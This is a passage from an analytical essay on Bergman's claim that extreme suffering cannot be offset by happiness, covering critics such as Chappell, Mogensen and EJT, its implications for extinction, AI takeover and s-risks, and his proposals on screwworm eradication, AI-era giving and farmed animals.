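Very short experiences raise a related problem. Bergman began the essay wanting to say that no amount of happiness can offset even an instant of extreme suffering, but he lost confidence in this and left the question open. He also tentatively holds that suffering for twice as long is twice as bad. Seventy years contain about 2.2 quadrillion microseconds. If a finite amount of happiness can offset each one, then 2.2 quadrillion times that amount can offset all 70 years. So he must either say that no amount of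 happiness can offset a microsecond of torture or give up the rule about duration.

### Bergman's partial retreat

Bergman described the objections from Bruce and EJT as the strongest he had received. After more thought, he dropped his first two answers to Bruce and wrote that he had "updated nontrivially (though certainly not all the way)" towards thinking he was wrong about the substantive claim. His remaining answer was that a small physical change might cause a huge change in how suffering feels. He tentatively thought that if it can't, his claim was more or less disproved. He still found it very strange that refusing the torture deal would commit anyone to giving up "divine bliss" for a barely noticeable reduction in suffering, though he admitted that this was partly motivated reasoning. None of this affects the logical claim, which needs only the example with pairs.

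EJT suggested a fallback position: extreme suffering can be offset, but only by an enormous amount of happiness, perhaps trillions upon trillions of years of bliss for one second of a cluster headache. EJT thought this would have the same practical implications as Bergman's view, which is nearly true for large risks but not for tiny ones. If offsetting one second takes 10²⁴ years of bliss, then avoiding a 10⁻³⁰ chance of that second is worth giving up at most 10⁻⁶ years of bliss, or about half a minute, so the ice cream problem mostly goes away.

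However, the number of happy lives needed to make up for torture can't be arbitrarily large. Kwa imagined a scale of headaches on which each level is ten times worse than the one below. A number around 10⁵⁰, which is about as many minds as could physically exist, allows 50 levels. A number with ten billion digits allows ten billion levels, and we would then have to give everyone on Earth a headache at level 10,000,000,000 to spare one person a headache at level 10,000,000,010. That is nearly as hard to accept as Bruce's option B. A large but more moderate number explains why people refuse the torture deal about as well as an infinite one does, and it avoids most of the objections, so it seems the better-supported view.

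### Another route to the same conclusion

Mogensen reaches a conclusion close to Bergman's without asking what anyone would choose for themselves. He considers whole lives instead of moments, and argues from two main premises:

- Some number of lives spent in torture, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- However many good lives you add to a population, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes the change bad overall.

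He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings never go in a circle, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. So a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones, so a single tortured life does too.

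The first premise is easier to believe than Bergman's choice of B, because it compares lives of very different quality. But a series of small steps connects torture to a life that is almost worth living, so anyone convinced by EJT's argument has a reason to reject the premise. Mogensen himself doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable.

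One way out he discusses is to reject the second premise by giving each life two scores. The first covers what is deeply important, such as meaning and autonomy, and always takes priority over the second, which covers more trivial goods and bads. A slightly bad life might be (0, −1) and an excellent one (1, 0). A trillion slightly bad lives and one excellent life then add up to (1, −10¹²), which counts as good overall.

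These are much like Bergman's pairs, and they support his logical claim, since they let a utilitarian add up welfare without putting it on a single number line. But they don't support his substantive claim. If a tortured life is (−1, 0), two excellent lives more than offset it. Bergman's pairs prevent offsetting only because he gives suffering a top tier but doesn't give happiness one. He acknowledges in a footnote that some happiness might also belong to a higher tier, but replies that it wouldn't necessarily offset eternal torture.

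## What he concludes about extinction, AI and near-term causes

In the 2025 essay, Bergman wants longtermists to ask how to get a flourishing future with as little unacceptably severe suffering as possible, rather than how to get the largest flourishing future. He suspects this means spending more on preventing extreme suffering, taking s-risks seriously and being more careful about creating beings that can suffer. He offers these only as rough suggestions and says much more needs to be written about them.

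A project that looks excellent by the usual standard can look bad under the new goal. Suppose a plan to settle other planets would give ten trillion people good lives, except for one in a billion whose suffering would be non-offsettable. A classical utilitarian would weigh ten thousand terrible lives against nearly ten trillion good ones and approve. Bergman would have to oppose the plan unless it prevented at least as much extreme suffering elsewhere.

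### Would extinction be better?

Any long future will almost certainly contain some extreme suffering, so Bergman's view seems to imply that a universe without sentient life is better than even a very happy one. Bergman replies that classical utilitarians also prefer an empty world to one with more suffering than happiness, and that this is sometimes the right answer. He thinks a painless end to all sentience would obviously be better than a thousand people being tortured forever with no happiness anywhere, if those were the only options. But his critics worry about a harder case, in which the future also contains a great deal of happiness.

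Bergman firmly rejects the idea that his views call for harming anyone. He isn't certain of his theory, and he wants to cooperate and compromise with people who have different values. He also points out that nobody can end all sentience. Killing every human would leave the wild animals, life could evolve again on a dead Earth, and there may be aliens. Persuading people not to have children wouldn't work either, because those who wanted children would replace those who didn't. He admits that this impossibility is "suspiciously convenient" for him, but says it is true.

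He also warns against irreversible acts that a small group could carry out alone. If ten groups could each take such a step, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 65%. Bergman therefore wants safeguards such as broad agreement among thoughtful people and ways to stop anyone from acting alone. He concedes that a naive reading of his theory might still favor destroying the universe if someone had the means and was sure it would reduce non-offsettable suffering. Nobody is in that position, and he thinks people should judge the theory on its merits anyway.

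The point about impossibility reassures people, but it also changes the comparison to one between a world with humans and a world without them, rather than one with suffering and one without. Suppose wild animals would go through a trillion episodes of extreme suffering if humans died out, and surviving humans would prevent half of these. If humans also created digital minds that suffered two trillion episodes, survival would be worse, at 2.5 trillion against 1 trillion. If the digital minds suffered only 0.2 trillion, survival would be better, at 0.7 trillion. So Bergman's theory favors an end to all sentience but doesn't by itself settle whether human extinction would be better than survival.

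An AI takeover wouldn't end suffering either. Bergman says it would put a different and "plausibly morally worse" agent in control of the future and of digital minds. This gives him a reason to prevent a takeover even if he doubts that human survival is good. How strong that reason is depends on how an AI would compare morally with humans, who run factory farms. An AI that cared nothing about feelings might create no sentient minds, or it might create trillions to do its work and ignore their pain. Bergman doesn't argue for either possibility over the other.

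Despite this uncertainty, he has taken a hard line on AI companies. In October 2024, after Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to free its business from the control of its non-profit board, Bergman urged Open Philanthropy to sue OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of effective altruism and had given OpenAI $30 million. He thought a lawsuit could delay the change, win a large settlement to spend on good causes and show that companies couldn't take advantage of donors. His post didn't explain the legal basis for a lawsuit, and one commenter asked what it would be.

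### Chappell's four futures

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that the essay's practical points don't address the objection, which is about what the theory implies in principle. If a theory of death implied that killing him in his sleep would not harm him, he wrote, the theory would be no more plausible if he turned out to be invincible. He agreed that annihilation is better than some futures, but found it incredible that annihilation could be better than a broadly utopian future, or that a single being's suffering could make the whole universe bad no matter what happened to everyone else.

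Chappell also doubted that moral uncertainty could help. If you think Bergman's theory is more likely than its rivals, it is hard to see why the less likely value of happiness should outweigh the more likely badness of suffering that nothing can offset. A strict moral rule against annihilation could change that, but Bergman's own example of a thousand people tortured forever makes such a rule hard to believe. Chappell thought the warning about irreversible acts was stronger, and took it to rest on a deeper doubt that a more rational person might give Bergman's theory almost no weight.

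Bergman admitted that preferring annihilation to utopia seems counterintuitive, but he didn't think this was overwhelming evidence against his view. He suspected people might really be reacting to the use of force. He asked whether an outsider should forcibly stop a society that had deliberated at length, considered what future people would want and unanimously chosen to end. He readily accepted that one being's suffering could make the universe bad, and said that classical utilitarianism allows this too if the suffering is great enough. He had no answer yet on moral uncertainty.

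Chappell pointed out a difference between the two theories: on the classical one, enough happiness elsewhere can always restore the balance. He then removed the outsider from Bergman's example and replaced force with accidents, which gave him four futures to rank:

| Chappell's rank | What everyone agrees on | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Life should continue, despite some severe suffering | The broadly utopian future arrives as expected |
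| 2 | It would be better to end | People die out by having no children, but a laboratory accident creates new humans, who build a similar future |
| 3 | It would be better to end | A freak black hole swallows the Earth before anyone notices |
| 4 (worst) | Life should continue, despite some severe suffering | The same black hole swallows the Earth |

He said that any view that prefers either black hole to the first future deserves almost no credence. Bergman's theory appears to prefer both.

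Part of this ranking has little to do with offsetting. If only experiences matter, the two black holes are equally good because nobody notices either of them, and a classical hedonistic utilitarian would have to agree. The comparison between a black hole and a utopia is the one that tests Bergman's theory, and most people will probably side with Chappell there. But this is an intuition about a case, like Bergman's refusal of 70 years of torture, and Chappell doesn't say how much happiness would make the torture worth accepting.

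Bergman suggested a compromise in which happiness could make up for severe suffering when the alternative is no population at all, but beyond some level, extra happiness could no longer justify certain harms. He wasn't sure such a theory could work. He thought it was promising as a bargain between people with different values, but not as a candidate for the moral truth.

Chappell also argued that bargaining between moral views wouldn't help someone who is more than 50% confident in Bergman's theory, since the majority would win. This seems to overlook that the two sides could trade. Nobody can end all sentience, so the suffering-focused side could drop that aim at almost no loss, in exchange for more spending on s-risks. But it gives up so little only because annihilation is out of reach, so the trade doesn't answer Chappell's objection in principle. Bergman's partial retreat does more to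 answer it, because if an enormous amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, a large enough utopia can be better than nothing.

### Eradicating the screwworm

Bergman's near-term proposals mostly concern suffering that is already happening. On October 6, 2023, he recommended a closer look at eradicating the New World screwworm, after hearing the biologist Kevin Esvelt make the case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The screwworm fly lays its eggs in the wounds of mammals and birds, even wounds as small as a tick bite. The larvae drill into living flesh, and the bacteria they cultivate attract more flies. Esvelt said people with an infestation get morphine immediately because the pain is so severe.

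The United States and its neighbors had cleared the fly from North America by releasing huge numbers of sterile flies. The females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male has no young. Esvelt thought South America had too many screwworms for this method. He proposed a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an insect's offspring and so spreads through a wild population. Uruguay, which loses about 0.1% of its GDP to the fly, was working on a local version.

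Esvelt estimated that about a billion (10⁹) animals a year host the larvae. An insect species typically lasts several million years, so he multiplied by 10⁶ years to get 10¹⁵ animals eaten alive. Another century of factory farming would involve about 10¹³ chickens and pigs. He concluded that eradicating the fly would do more for animals than ending factory farming tomorrow, unless life on a factory farm is a hundred times worse than being eaten alive.

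This depends on what would happen to the fly otherwise. If people were going to eradicate it in a hundred years anyway, eradicating it now would spare only 10¹¹ animals, a hundredth of the number on farms. Esvelt's larger figure requires some chance that nobody will ever do it. If that chance is 1%, eradicating it now would spare an expected 10¹³ animals, about the same as the number on farms.

Bergman's main addition is the argument that anyone who sees a real chance of human extinction, disempowerment or social collapse in the next ten years should want the fly gone soon, because people may not be able to do it later. This works for disasters that remove humans and leave the wildlife, but less well for a takeover by an AI that covers the Earth with machinery, since that would remove the fly's hosts too.

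The estimate also counts animals without accounting for how long each one suffers. If a chicken suffers for six weeks and a screwworm's host for one, the hundredfold advantage shrinks to about seventeenfold. And an animal that escapes the larvae will still die of something, perhaps painfully. Even so, Bergman's near-term and longtermist reasons both favor eradication. It would help animals and poor farmers now and prevent suffering that could otherwise go on for a million years. He also can't assume that wild animals would be better off without humans, since no other species could get rid of the fly.

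### Helping the poorest people through the arrival of AI

Effective altruists often treat AI as a longtermist cause and malaria as a near-term one. In June 2023, Bergman argued that this division was leaving a lot of good undone. He considered only people alive now and those born before AI greatly speeds up economic growth. He hypothesized that donors planning to fund programs like those recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for supporting malaria nets, should invest the money instead, perhaps in technology shares. They would then spend it on the same kinds of people within 25 years, and possibly within one.

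He gave two reasons. The first is that AI makes it unusually hard to know what will help people most. The second is that AI could make the owners of companies much richer while leaving the world's poorest people no better off. A middle-class Westerner may at least have some money in the stock market, but the poorest own no shares and might get nothing without redistribution or easier migration. A foundation could invest on their behalf.

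A commenter, MHR, drew the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. MHR argued that if safe, transformative AI is likely within 25 years, living to see it is worth a great deal, so donors should save lives as fast as they can.

The disagreement depends on who will share in the gains. If the poorest people will, a child who survives malaria today may have an extraordinarily good life, and there is less need for a fund to help that child later. If they won't, survival is worth about as much as it is now, and the fund could matter a lot. At around $4,000 per life, a donor who invests $4,000 and sees it grow tenfold could save ten people later at the same price. But someone who dies while the money is growing gets nothing from it. Bergman's hypothesis therefore requires an unequal future and either high returns or much better ways of helping later.

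Bergman discussed the subject again with Arthur Wright, a graduate student in economics, in a podcast episode released on April 11, 2024. In the transcript, published in *Explore every episode of the podcast Pigeon Hour*, he says that AI will be at least as important as the internet and perhaps much more so. He thought people who prioritized AI were winning the argument, for obvious reasons, and didn't want to repeat their case. According to an AI-written summary of the episode, he suggested campaigning for a global basic income to help people alive today, and Wright expected AI to make workers more productive rather than replace them.

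Wright's main disagreement was about ethics. He granted that maximizing total happiness might mean focusing on AI and animals, but he wasn't sure enough of that goal to commit to any one cause. He preferred to spread his efforts across several moral outlooks.

*Non AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, a later forum post, takes up Bergman's complaint about near-term funders. It puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within one to six years at 50% or more, and argues that funders outside the field still don't act as if they believe this. Near-term and longtermist donors can both act on such a forecast, but they would fund different things. A fund or a basic income for the poor does little to prevent an AI takeover, and a takeover could make either worthless.

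### Farmed animals and Open Philanthropy

Bergman's fundraising has mostly been for animals. Around New Year 2024, he and three friends raised money on Twitter for the EA Animal Welfare Fund, promising to record a podcast episode while drunk if donations reached $10,000. They had raised $28,945 by March 9. Bergman called the fund "a strong contender for the best use of money in the universe".

That August, Bergman complained that few effective altruists give mainly to what they would say is the best use of their money. He thought most of the movement's money wasn't going to what its donors would call the best use either, because Open Philanthropy was still spending most of its money on human health and development. This had lowered his trust that other forum users were acting on the movement's principles, though he said he didn't doubt that they wanted to make the world better.

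A commenter called JWS replied that hardly anyone thinks one cause is best and then knowingly funds another. Open Philanthropy's staff counted an animal's welfare for less, relative to a human's, than some other researchers did. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, appeared to believe sincerely in dividing money between different moral outlooks. JWS concluded that Bergman simply disagreed with them about what does the most good.

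Another commenter, Jason, defended spreading donations across charities. If donors who each support five charities all switched to one, the average charity would lose 80% of its donors, even if total donations stayed the same. Charities that rely on a handful of donors are easily hurt when one leaves. Bergman conceded that he might have overestimated how widely people accept the principle of giving only where the need is greatest.

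JWS seems to have the stronger argument. Bergman's own proposal to let rival moral views bargain is close to what Open Philanthropy does, so he can't object to dividing the money as such. He can object to how small a share animals get, but that objection depends on how much they can suffer and what the money would achieve, not on whether donors are sincere.

MacAskill largely agrees with Bergman about farmed animals. In *New interview with Will MacAskill* (2025), recorded for a later fundraiser in the same series, he called factory farming "so stark and so unnecessary" and said he would like it to become more prominent in effective altruism. He thought the movement had put human health first partly because he and other founders had started there.

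The near-term case for farmed animals fits less easily with Bergman's longtermism. Suppose $1,000 spares a thousand animals from extreme suffering. If an s-risk would have 10²⁴ victims, spending the same money to lower its probability by 10⁻²¹ would spare as many in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill use the same arithmetic for extinction, and Bergman can't easily reject it because he refuses to ignore tiny probabilities. He could reply that nobody knows which projects would lower an s-risk even that much, while campaigns for farmed animals have results that people can check. The essay doesn't compare the two.

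### What small donors can still do

In his most recent comments on giving, from 2026, Bergman discusses how ordinary donors should respond to the fortunes that people at the AI company Anthropic stand to make from selling their shares. He thinks individuals should act more like grantmakers, because they might know about opportunities that a new billionaire has no time to find, such as "your Twitter follower who could do something great with $1k". He also expects the extra money to make each additional dollar do a little less good, so he thinks taking a job at a trading firm such as Jane Street to donate is slightly less attractive than before, though still pretty good. Keeping a couple of thousand dollars ready for one-off opportunities now looks slightly better to him.

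Figures Bergman collected in December 2023 suggest that such opportunities might include small animal welfare projects. Only nine of the Animal Welfare Fund's 250 grants, or about 4%, were for less than $10,000, compared with 31% at the Long-Term Future Fund. Commenters said that the animal fund mostly supports organizations, while the Long-Term Future Fund often pays individuals to study or do research. The gap may therefore mean that animal welfare has few small projects worth funding, rather than that funders are missing them.

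*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, a blog post on the same expected wealth, recommends giving more now because donations will probably do much more good in the next few months than in a few years. This is nearly the opposite of Bergman's 2023 advice to invest money meant for the global poor. Growth in AI shares makes waiting more attractive, but it also creates rich donors who may fund the best projects first. His 2026 advice to keep some money on hand makes most sense for projects too small or obscure for those donors to find.
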